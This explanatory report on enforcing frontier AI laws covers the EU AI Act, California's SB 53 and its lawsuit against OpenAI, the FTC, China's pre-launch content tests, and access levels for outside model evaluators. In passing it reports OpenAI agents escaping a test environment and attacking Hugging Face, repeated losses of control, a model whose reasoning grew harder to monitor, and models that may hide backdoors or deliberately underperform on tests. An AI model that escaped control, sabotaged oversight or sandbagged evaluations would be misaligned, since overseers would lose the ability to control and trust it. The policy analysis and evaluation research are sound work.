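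Such a law may also discourage caution. If OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence before treating the model as High, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for criticizing the company. A company's lawyers might conclude that it should make its promises vague and apply its highest risk levels sparingly. Public pressure partly counters this, because researchers and journalists can read the frameworks and complain about weak ones.

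The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a finding or penalty over the release.

### California sues OpenAI

California acted over a different matter, and its lawsuit relies on much older law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an investigation of OpenAI's cybersecurity that goes beyond the attack on Hugging Face.

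Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which mentions AI. It does not cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, so a breach of another statute can support a case under it. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community.

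Beyond missing documents, the state alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could take destructive and deceptive actions, removed safeguards while training and testing them, and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

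This claim that a developer's conduct was unsafe comes closer to substantive assessment than anything the EU has done in public. But much of the evidence described in the complaint consists of past incidents, what OpenAI and others disclosed about them, and differences between OpenAI's public assurances and its practice. The state does not need to run the models to show that they broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI has acknowledged it. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards, which is again a matter of consistency.

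The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing, during the investigation, to provide details of all the incidents the company knows about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Such an order could affect how OpenAI tests its models far more than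 a $1 million penalty would.

Other states have also used general laws, mostly over harm to chatbot users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026) lists claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI falsely assured users its product was safe when it encourages self-harm and violence. To prove such a claim, a state again needs evidence about the model's behaviour, in this case what the chatbot does to its users. It would not have to establish what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

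### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

At the federal level, CAISI can test models but cannot punish a developer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can take a developer to court, but no law sets a standard for frontier models that it can enforce. Its main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce.

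A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Larkfield's 99% claim about its filter could be deceptive if it was false and appeared in an advertisement.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test is closer to a judgement about safety. The FTC could use it against a developer whose weak security exposed its customers' data, even if the developer had made no promises about security. Harm to a stranger, such as a company that a model attacks, is harder to address under a law about consumers. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It usually seeks an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek penalties if the company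 violates it.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The scope of its inquiry is less certain. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who told the news site Axios that the FTC was looking into possible consumer-protection violations. The source said the FTC had asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about the companies' privacy policies. It also planned to seek testimony from top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later, according to the source.

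If that account is right, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers about safety with what happened internally. California relies on the same kind of evidence in its lawsuit. The FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint or settlement from this investigation by early December.

### China's test before launch

China is the main exception to the pattern. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so an escape from a test environment like OpenAI's would fall largely outside them.

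The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, specifies how to carry out the assessment. It is formally only recommended, but the authorities use its requirements when they consider a filing. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must build banks of test questions and draw random samples from them.

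| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether answers are acceptable across the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions that it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions that it should not refuse | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

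The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture.

These pass marks are performance standards. A regulator that receives the results does not have to argue about how safe a model must be, because the standard sets a number. For example, a model that gives 90 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, while one that gives 110 fails.

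The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to. It then submits its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also put their own questions to the model before the national regulator completes the filing. This makes China's system more demanding than one that relies only on a developer's report, although the company still writes the questions for its own assessment and could choose easy ones.

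China's tests mostly measure content, especially political content. They do not measure how well a model can find software vulnerabilities, help a trained biologist or evade its developer's control. If Larkfield launched its model in China, officials might reject it for a wrong answer about Chinese history. Its ability to solve 90 of 200 hacking exercises would not count against it in any of the three tests, as long as it refused the questions it was supposed to refuse. So China shows that a regulator can require a model to pass a test before release, but not that anyone has a comparable test for catastrophic risk.

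Content is also easier to test than a dangerous ability, because a person can check an answer against a list that the government controls.

China also enforces the filing requirement itself. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services that have completed filing, and these included 346 services by the end of March 2025. An official who finds a public chatbot missing from the lists can act without testing it. In April 2025, the regulator started a campaign against the misuse of AI that targeted, among other things, products that had skipped filing. By June, it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. That total also covers other violations, such as tools for making fake images of people without their consent, so the number of unfiled services is unclear.

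Chinese officials have also punished a service for its output. In 2024, the internet regulator's office in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, warned an AI writing website that had generated prohibited content and suspended its AI writing function for 15 days. Officials therefore check both whether a service has filed and what its model produces, and they can act on either without establishing how capable the model is.

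The table compares the record in each jurisdiction up to early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What the regulator checks | Who checks | Possible sanction | Public enforcement so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU (AI Act) | Documents and answers to questions, and the model itself if the Commission chooses | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | Requests for information to more than 30 companies; no known fine or model evaluation |
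| California (SB 53) | Frameworks, reports, incident reports and the truth of statements | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| California (general law) | Whether OpenAI misled the public or endangered it | Attorney general, with a court deciding | Civil penalties, orders to change practices, loss of profits | Lawsuit against OpenAI, undecided |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Registration, and otherwise much the same as SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1,000 a day for registration failures; otherwise up to $1 million, then $3 million | None, as the duties start in January 2027 |
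| United States (FTC Act) | Deceptive or unfair practices | FTC | Orders, and usually penalties only for violating them | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| China (Interim Measures) | Filing, and the content of a model's answers | Cyberspace Administration and its local offices | Refusal to complete a filing, warnings, suspension; fines under other laws | Tests before filing; action against more than 3,500 AI products in 2025, for various violations |

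## Why is a missing document easier to act on than a dangerous model?

An official with a web browser and a copy of the law can prove that a required document is missing. To prove that a model is too dangerous, the official has to establish how much danger the law allows and how much the model adds, then defend both findings against the company that built it. This difference explains much of what regulators have done so far. How legislators wrote the laws, the size of the agencies and the short time they have had also matter, though the evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

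### What an agency would have to prove

Suppose Larkfield has published no summary of its training content, and the AI Office also suspects that Larkfield's model gives attackers too much help. The table compares the two cases under the AI Act.

| | Missing training summary | Unacceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion | Larkfield must publish a summary on the AI Office's template | Larkfield must mitigate systemic risk, but the Act has no figure for how much may remain |
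| Evidence | Larkfield's website and the model's release date | Tests of the model and its safeguards, and a comparison with the tools attackers already have |
| Causal claim | None | The model adds to the risk, and a safeguard that Larkfield left out would have reduced it |
| Likely defence | The model is older than August 2025, so the summary is not due until August 2027 | The tests were unrealistic, free tools are just as useful, and Larkfield followed its own framework |
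| Cost of accusing Larkfield wrongly | An apology | A useful model off the market, a defeat in court, and doubts about the agency's next test |
| Cost of clearing Larkfield wrongly | Rights holders wait longer for information | An attack that the agency might have prevented |

The missing summary is a breach even if nobody wanted to read it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also show that Larkfield acted intentionally or negligently, but a company that overlooks a published deadline has little defense against a finding of negligence.

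Suppose testers find that an amateur attacker breaks into a practice network in 25 of 100 attempts with free tools, and in 40 of 100 with Larkfield's model. The AI Office's case about risk would then depend on three claims that Larkfield could contest: that the 15 extra successes would carry over to real networks, that 15 is too many, and that Larkfield could have lowered the number with a safeguard.

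The US Department of Agriculture had a similar problem when it set limits, alongside its HACCP rules, on the *Salmonella* that processors' meat could contain. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by Supreme Beef Processors that these limits exceeded the department's legal authority. As Coglianese and Lazer explain, the tests partly measured contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the plant. A test could therefore detect the bacteria without showing that the processor was responsible. The ruling concerned the department's powers under its own statutes, so it sets no precedent for AI, but a model developer could similarly argue that the danger came from software a customer had connected to the model, or from information that anyone could already find.

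The contrast between the two cases is greatest when the document is missing entirely and the model has not yet caused harm. If Larkfield publishes a summary that is too thin, the AI Office has to argue about what "sufficiently detailed" means. Once a model has caused harm, its danger is much easier to prove, as in California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. Danger is hardest to prove before anything has gone wrong, when acting on it would do the most good.

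The difficulty of proof also weakens the threat of a fine. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm takes a costly safety measure only if it would lose more, on average, by skipping it. That expected loss depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Larkfield's maximum fine is €60 million. If a better filter would cost it €50 million, including lost sales, the Commission would need a better than 83% chance (50 ÷ 60) of proving the breach and imposing the full fine. If a training summary costs €1 million to write, a 2% chance is enough. Larkfield would also worry about lawsuits, its reputation and a recall, so the real gap may be smaller, but the fine still gives it far more reason to publish a summary than to build a better filter.

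### When it makes sense to regulate plans

Legislators can have good reasons to ask for a plan instead of a result. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the type of rule matters only because research, monitoring and enforcement cost money. The best choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the outcome it cares about, and on how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time.

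| | Firms are similar and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome is cheap to measure | Performance standard or prescribed means | Performance standard |
| Outcome is costly to measure | Prescribed means | Management-based regulation |

A performance standard can work without direct measurement of the outcome if the government can easily measure something that tracks it closely. For example, a government can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the process, without a detector on the chimney.

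Frontier AI fits the bottom row of the table. The catastrophes that legislators worry about are rare or have never happened, and regulators have no agreed substitute measure that predicts them. Chemical safety is similar. Coglianese and Lazer note that accidents were unlikely in any given plant and that nobody had devised a simple laboratory test for whether a plant handles its chemicals safely.

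It is less obvious that frontier AI belongs in the right-hand column. The federal rule on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 workplaces, from drug factories to public sewage works. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, and those companies build broadly similar products. But the technology and what customers do with it change quickly, so a rule that prescribed a particular training method or safeguard could be out of date within a year. The argument for management-based rules therefore still holds for frontier AI, but more because of the pace of change than the variety of firms.

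A frontier AI regulator has perhaps a few dozen developers to oversee, so it could study each one's safety framework line by line. An agency that oversees thousands of sites lacks the resources to approve every plan in advance. Canada's better-funded regulator approved fish processors' safety plans before they took effect, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked them afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that if a regulator cannot judge the planning, firms will tend to write plans that keep their own costs down. Their theory is therefore a reason for legislators to require plans, but it does not justify an agency checking only that the plans exist.

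### Does this rule out performance standards?

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this reasoning to general-purpose models. A harmful result might be a racist reply, a dangerous instruction or a software flaw. The model's design, data preparation and training can each change the results. Coglianese and Crum argue that the outputs that matter may be too numerous to list, hard to define, or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor.

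They make an exception for AI that performs a narrow, well-defined task or forms part of a larger system that a regulator can test, such as a car's brakes. For general-purpose models, they say only that performance tests will be "more difficult". They even suggest a possible rule that would require developers to make a chatbot respond in a set way, for example with details of a crisis hotline, when a user asks how to harm themselves.

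That rule would be a small requirement about behaviour, and legislators could write more like it. The argument shows only that no single uniform test can cover everything a general-purpose model does, so a regulator might still be able to set a standard for one particular danger. Coglianese and Lazer accept that a government can divide a problem into parts and choose a different type of rule for each, as the Department of Agriculture did when it added limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the duty to plan. China's pass marks for chatbots also show that a government can set a numerical standard for a general-purpose model, at least for the content of its answers.

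The EU could, for example, require Larkfield's filter to block at least 99% of a secret set of malicious requests. A regulator could enforce that much more easily than a duty to "mitigate" risk. But the regulator would have to keep the requests up to date, and a filter that passed might still fail against a determined attacker. The reliability of such tests is a separate problem from enforceability, and it may be the larger one for catastrophic risks.

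Narrow standards would also leave gaps. The Department of Agriculture thought its bacteria limits were inadequate as the main way to keep meat safe, because it could test only a few samples and some meat had to ship before the laboratory results came back. A regulator that tested models only for known dangers would miss new ones, so it would still need developers to look for them. Performance standards could therefore add to the duty to plan but not replace it.

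Before setting such a standard, legislators would have to decide which result they want. Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review that voluntary guidelines around the world call for algorithms that are "fair", "safe" or "explainable", words that are far from something a regulator could measure. More research could improve the measurements, but legislators would still have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

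### When developers write their own limits

The EU and California largely let developers set their own risk thresholds. Regulators then have a specific standard to enforce, but it is one the developer chose.

Coglianese and Lazer describe how regulators under any management-based law must choose how specific to make its requirements. Inspectors cannot apply requirements consistently if they are too vague, and some may interpret the gaps in the companies' favour, but requirements that are too specific take away the flexibility that made this type of law attractive. Regulators have often combined a general binding rule with detailed, formally optional guidance. The EU has done this with the AI Act and the Code, except on the central question of how much risk is acceptable.

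Binding a company to its own plan can also discourage it from looking for problems. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to gain $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it on average, before the cost of planning. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, planning loses the firm $100,000 on average. The firm would then rather not look. A law can make the planning compulsory too, as the AI Act and SB 53 do, but requiring a risk assessment is much easier than making a company search hard for problems.

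Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that choices about values can also pass as technical ones. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes its abilities hard to test, because a refusal could mean that the model can't do the task or that it won't. OpenAI counted refusals as successes at the task. It disclosed this cautious choice, but didn't identify it in the report as a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

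How a developer counts refusals can decide whether it releases a model. Larkfield's framework treats a model as too dangerous to release if it solves more than half of 200 hacking exercises. In the final test, the model solves 90, fails 90 and refuses 20. If Larkfield counts the refusals as successes, the score is 110 out of 200, and it can't release the model. It can release the model if it counts them as failures, which makes the score 90 out of 200, or leaves them out, which makes it 90 out of 180, exactly half. An official who saw only the final score might not realize that the result depended on how Larkfield counted the refusals.

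Martino Lena also cites OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's alignment, roughly its tendency to behave as its developer intends, as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitoring. She argues that more experts or better tests would not fully settle such cases, because the experts would still be grading the model against the developer's own standards.

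This argument applies more strongly to thresholds than to scoring. A specialist with Larkfield's raw results could recalculate the score in a few minutes, but no calculation would show that the limit should be half of the exercises rather than a third. The Code requires developers to justify their criteria but, according to Martino Lena, leaves them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification.

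She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the steps at which developers have to make value judgements, and that developers explain what they decided at each step and why. The AI Office could then compare companies and challenge the ones that stood out. She does not want it to set fixed safety standards, which she thinks is too optimistic when the technology changes so fast. Her proposal would create another document to file, but it would also give officials specific choices to argue with, rather than a general promise to manage risk.

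### Staff, skills and money

An agency also needs people who can do the work. The AI Office has 34 compliance staff, about one for each company that received its first requests, and 38 people on its safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, a figure that appears to leave out the safety team. The Commission has requested extra posts that would increase the AI Office's total staff by about a quarter.

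These numbers would limit any agency, but they alone do not explain why regulators prefer to act on documents. If ten developers had models with systemic risk, the safety team would have nearly four people for each developer. That might be enough to examine one or two models thoroughly, in line with Touzet's advice to focus on the leading developers. Reading every file from every company could take just as much staff time.

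A regulator's skills may matter more than its resources. Coglianese and Lazer describe two American food regulators that both had trouble judging safety plans, though their resources were very different. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year, and in about half of its inspections the chosen production line was not running, so inspectors could only review the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant at all times. They could see whether a plant was following its plan, but most lacked the training to judge whether the plan was good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

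The AI Office faces a version of both problems. It has the legal power to inspect a model closely, but it needs people who can find weaknesses that the developer's own staff missed, and developers want to hire the same people. Testing also takes computing power, because a capable model may need to work for hours on each of hundreds of exercises. The Commission does not appear to have published figures for the AI Office's testing budget, its computing power or what it pays specialists. All three plausibly limit the AI Office's testing, but public figures exist only for the staff shortage.

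The UK's AISI has the opposite problem, since it tests models regularly but cannot penalise their developers. The powers and much of the expertise are therefore in different institutions and, because the UK has left the EU, under different governments.

### Legal rights and political pressure

Developers' legal rights could also make an agency cautious. A company can see the Commission's file, answer its findings and go to court whether the case concerns a missing summary or a dangerous model, but it has much more to challenge when the evidence is a disputed test. Officials may therefore prefer cases they can prove from documents. This is an inference, as no official appears to have cited these rights as a reason for the AI Office's choice of cases.

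The Commission also appears to face political pressure from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. After it announced in 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition in online markets, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Before the Commission's AI powers took effect, however, researchers and civil society groups urged it in an open letter to use them "with confidence and resolve".

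No public evidence shows that Trump's threats have changed a decision under the AI Act. The Google case suggests that the Commission will fine a large American company when it thinks it has a strong case. The Commission also sent some of its first requests under the AI Act to American companies.

Even if the threats have had an effect, they would explain why the Commission imposed no fines better than why it started with documents, since a fine for a missing summary would also cost an American company money. Political pressure might still favour simple cases, because they are easier to defend in public and in court. But California and New York also wrote their laws mainly around documents, without a foreign government threatening them.

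### Simpler explanations

The normal order of an investigation may explain some of the pattern. Before an agency tests a model, it has to know which version it is testing, what safeguards surround it and which tests the developer has already run. Under the AI Act, the Commission must also find that the information it has gathered is insufficient before it evaluates a model to check compliance. A regulator would therefore begin by asking for documents whether or not it planned a thorough evaluation.

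The Commission's next steps will help to show which of these it is. If the AI Office starts evaluating models once it has studied the replies and built its testing facilities, the requests will look like preparation. If it only keeps sending letters for several years, the preparation explanation will become much weaker. Preparation could not explain California or New York in any case, because neither state's law provides for a later model evaluation.

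The age of the laws matters for the same reason. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its powers over model developers for four months, and SB 53 had been in force for eleven. A difficult case about a model's risk could easily take longer than that to prepare, while a case about a missing summary could be ready in weeks. More of the early cases would therefore be about documents, even if the agency had put equal effort into both kinds. But the fact that the laws are new cannot explain why legislators filled them with duties to write, publish and report.

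The strongest explanation for the states is that their regulators are applying the laws they have. California's attorney general cannot use SB 53 to punish a developer for releasing a dangerous model if the law does not prohibit it. The state's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, that bill required safety plans but also imposed a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages from a developer that failed in this duty and caused such harm. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which followed a year later, contained no such duty. New York also had a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk, but repealed it before it took effect.

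In both states, legislators wrote a rule about the danger itself, but it did not survive the political process. Nobody had shown that such a rule could not be enforced. Courts in many other fields decide whether people took reasonable care, often with expert witnesses who disagree.

This explanation works less well for the EU, because the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risk and allows the Commission to test models and take them off the market. If the Commission never uses these powers, it cannot say that it lacked them, although it could point to the missing threshold and its small staff.

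### The case for regulating the company

Legislators may also have decided that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this case in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. (Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) They argue that a frontier AI law should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its requirements should cover everything risky that those companies do, including how they handle their models.

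Part of the argument concerns which developers the law should cover. Training compute is a poor guide to danger, and lawyers could dispute whether it includes failed training runs or the computing power another model used to produce the training data. A law could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability, but researchers disagree about what those abilities are and how to measure them, and some may appear while the model is still in training. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to investigate what their models can do, since they could stay outside the law by not finding out.

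Their other main argument is that many risks do not come from any single model, so "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". A spy could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that keep a model under control. Two models might be harmless separately but dangerous together, if one can act skilfully on its own and the other contains the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

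One view is that AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Once a drug has left the factory, nothing the company does will usually make it more dangerous, so a regulator can approve the product. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing itself badly, so a regulator has to supervise the bank. The events of July 2026 partly fit this view. OpenAI's agents did the damage at Hugging Face, but California's lawsuit is largely about how OpenAI tested them and what it did with the warning signs.

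Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. The second is that smaller companies may one day build models that are just as dangerous. They concede that they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the companies at the frontier would still need their own rules.

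A spending limit is practical for an agency with few specialists because officials can check a company's accounts more easily than a model's abilities. SB 53 partly takes this approach by combining a revenue threshold with one for training compute.

A regulator may still need more than documents. Ball and Ramakrishnan list duties that range from publishing information to supervision like that of nuclear power plants, which includes site licences, security checks on staff and continuous inspection. They do not say how strict an AI law should be, and suggest that they may disagree about it. A regulator with inspectors inside Larkfield would still be regulating the company, but it would probably learn far more about the model than one that only read Larkfield's reports.

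## Who controls the access needed to judge a model?

A developer usually keeps a frontier model on its own servers, along with the model's training data, earlier test results and activity logs. Outsiders need the developer's consent or a legal order to judge the model, unless its weights are open, in which case anyone can download and examine it. But AISI, the UK's testing institute, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The models that outsiders can examine most freely are therefore some months behind the best.

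The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it by dividing access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

### What testers need

With black-box access, testers can send the model requests and read its answers but can't look inside it. Charnock and colleagues count some generous arrangements as black-box access, such as letting testers read the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) or switch off the filters around it. Black-box testing can reveal dangerous abilities before release, but testers can try only a tiny share of all possible requests, so the result depends heavily on which ones they choose.

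Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide. Testers can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word.

Suppose Larkfield's model has a 0.1% chance of complying with a request for attack code. Testers who send the request 1,000 times have a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of seeing only refusals. They would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the model comply. If every refusal begins with "Sorry" and the compliant answer begins with "Sure", the log-probabilities would show the 0.1% chance of "Sure" after a single request. At that rate, a model that receives such a request a million times would comply about 1,000 times.

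White-box access lets testers see all of a model's internals, including the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can also change those numbers and retrain the model towards any goal. This can uncover abilities that never appear in the model's answers, or signs that it is deliberately underperforming. The evidence for these methods comes from open models, since Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried them on a closed one.

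Testers also need information about the model. The table shows how much a developer might disclose.

| Information | Least disclosure | Fullest disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Topics and sources that the developer left out, and sensitive topics it kept in | A breakdown of the data, how the developer filtered it, and controlled searches of it |
| Set-up of the released product | The model's standing instructions and the tools it can use | The design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
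| The developer's own tests | Statements about what the tests found | Full reports, with transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them | The filters themselves, their thresholds, and the data used to train refusals |

At the low end, the information may be little more than an assurance. For example, OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that tests models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This is useful to know, but METR could not have verified it without seeing those results.

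The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Longer tests make this worse. In December 2026, AISI published results from an exercise in which models had to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers can run many copies at once, but sometimes they need to see how one run ends before they design the next. At that speed, they could complete three consecutive runs in a week, or 15 in 20 business days, which span four weeks.

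A longer test period also has drawbacks. It can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during testing that the public gets a different version from the one the testers examined.

More access of one kind can't fully make up for a lack of another. Testers who have all the training data but only black-box access would still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. Testers who get thousands of pages of internal reports but only a week to read them can't make much use of them.

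### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one below.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Black-box, with the chain of thought and versions without safeguards | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Full view of the internals, unrestricted retraining and direct access to the filters |
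| Information | Standing instructions, an outline of the training data, details of the safeguards, and statements about the developer's tests | Detailed test methods and settings | Breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
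| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Releases that depend on the test results |

The Code names these three standards, and Charnock and colleagues match each to a level. They consider Level 1 the minimum for a frontier model under the Code and Level 2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. But they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

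Charnock and colleagues base part of their case for the minimum on an inference from the Code. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators a model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should get the same access before release because the security risk and cost are similar. That is reasonable, but a developer could reply that the Code requires this access only after release.

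Experts who use the same access levels differ on what each one includes. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopt the levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, from a project that Google supported. They place the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions in Level 2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place both in Level 1. If Level 1 is the legal minimum, a developer has to share them only under Charnock and colleagues' version.

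The levels also affect what testers can conclude. At Level 1, testers might show that Larkfield's model solves at least 90 of the 200 hacking exercises, or that its filter lets through 300 malicious requests in 1,000. They couldn't conclude that 90 is the most the model can solve. At Level 2, they might raise the score to 120 by fine-tuning the model, and they could estimate the filter's failure rate more precisely. They could still miss an ability that neither prompting nor fine-tuning brings out. Level 3 would let them check Larkfield's reported results against its records and search the model's internals for such an ability, though failing to find one wouldn't prove that the model has none.

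Shallow access is therefore a bigger obstacle to showing that a model is safe than to finding a fault in it. A regulator may need only black-box access to show that Larkfield's claim about its filter is false. Once the model is on sale, the regulator could open an ordinary customer account, although request limits might keep the sample small and Larkfield might suspend an account that sends hundreds of malicious requests. A lack of special access better explains why regulators rarely say anything about how dangerous a model could be at its worst, or about models that are not yet on sale. It does not explain why they have not brought simple cases like the one about Larkfield's filter.

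### Who holds the data

A test measures a model's ability only if the model has not already been trained on the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers had long used to compare their models. OpenAI found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model's score could therefore be too high on some problems and too low on others.

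SWE-bench Verified measures coding skill, but published tests of hacking or biology have the same weakness. Outsiders sometimes catch a model reciting a published answer word for word. But a model may have learned from an answer without reciting it, and outsiders can't reliably rule this out without searching the training data. Charnock and colleagues report that no frontier developer appears to have given outside evaluators more than an outline of its training data.

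Testers can partly avoid the problem by writing their own questions and keeping them secret. In the United States, CAISI worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Max Fenkell of Scale said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (The US government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) In July 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps private, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

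Secret test questions may not stay secret for long. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer's staff could record each question and use it to train the next model. Under the EU's rules for its own evaluations, the Commission can require a developer to switch off such logging, but a testing institute that depends on the developer's voluntary cooperation can only request it.

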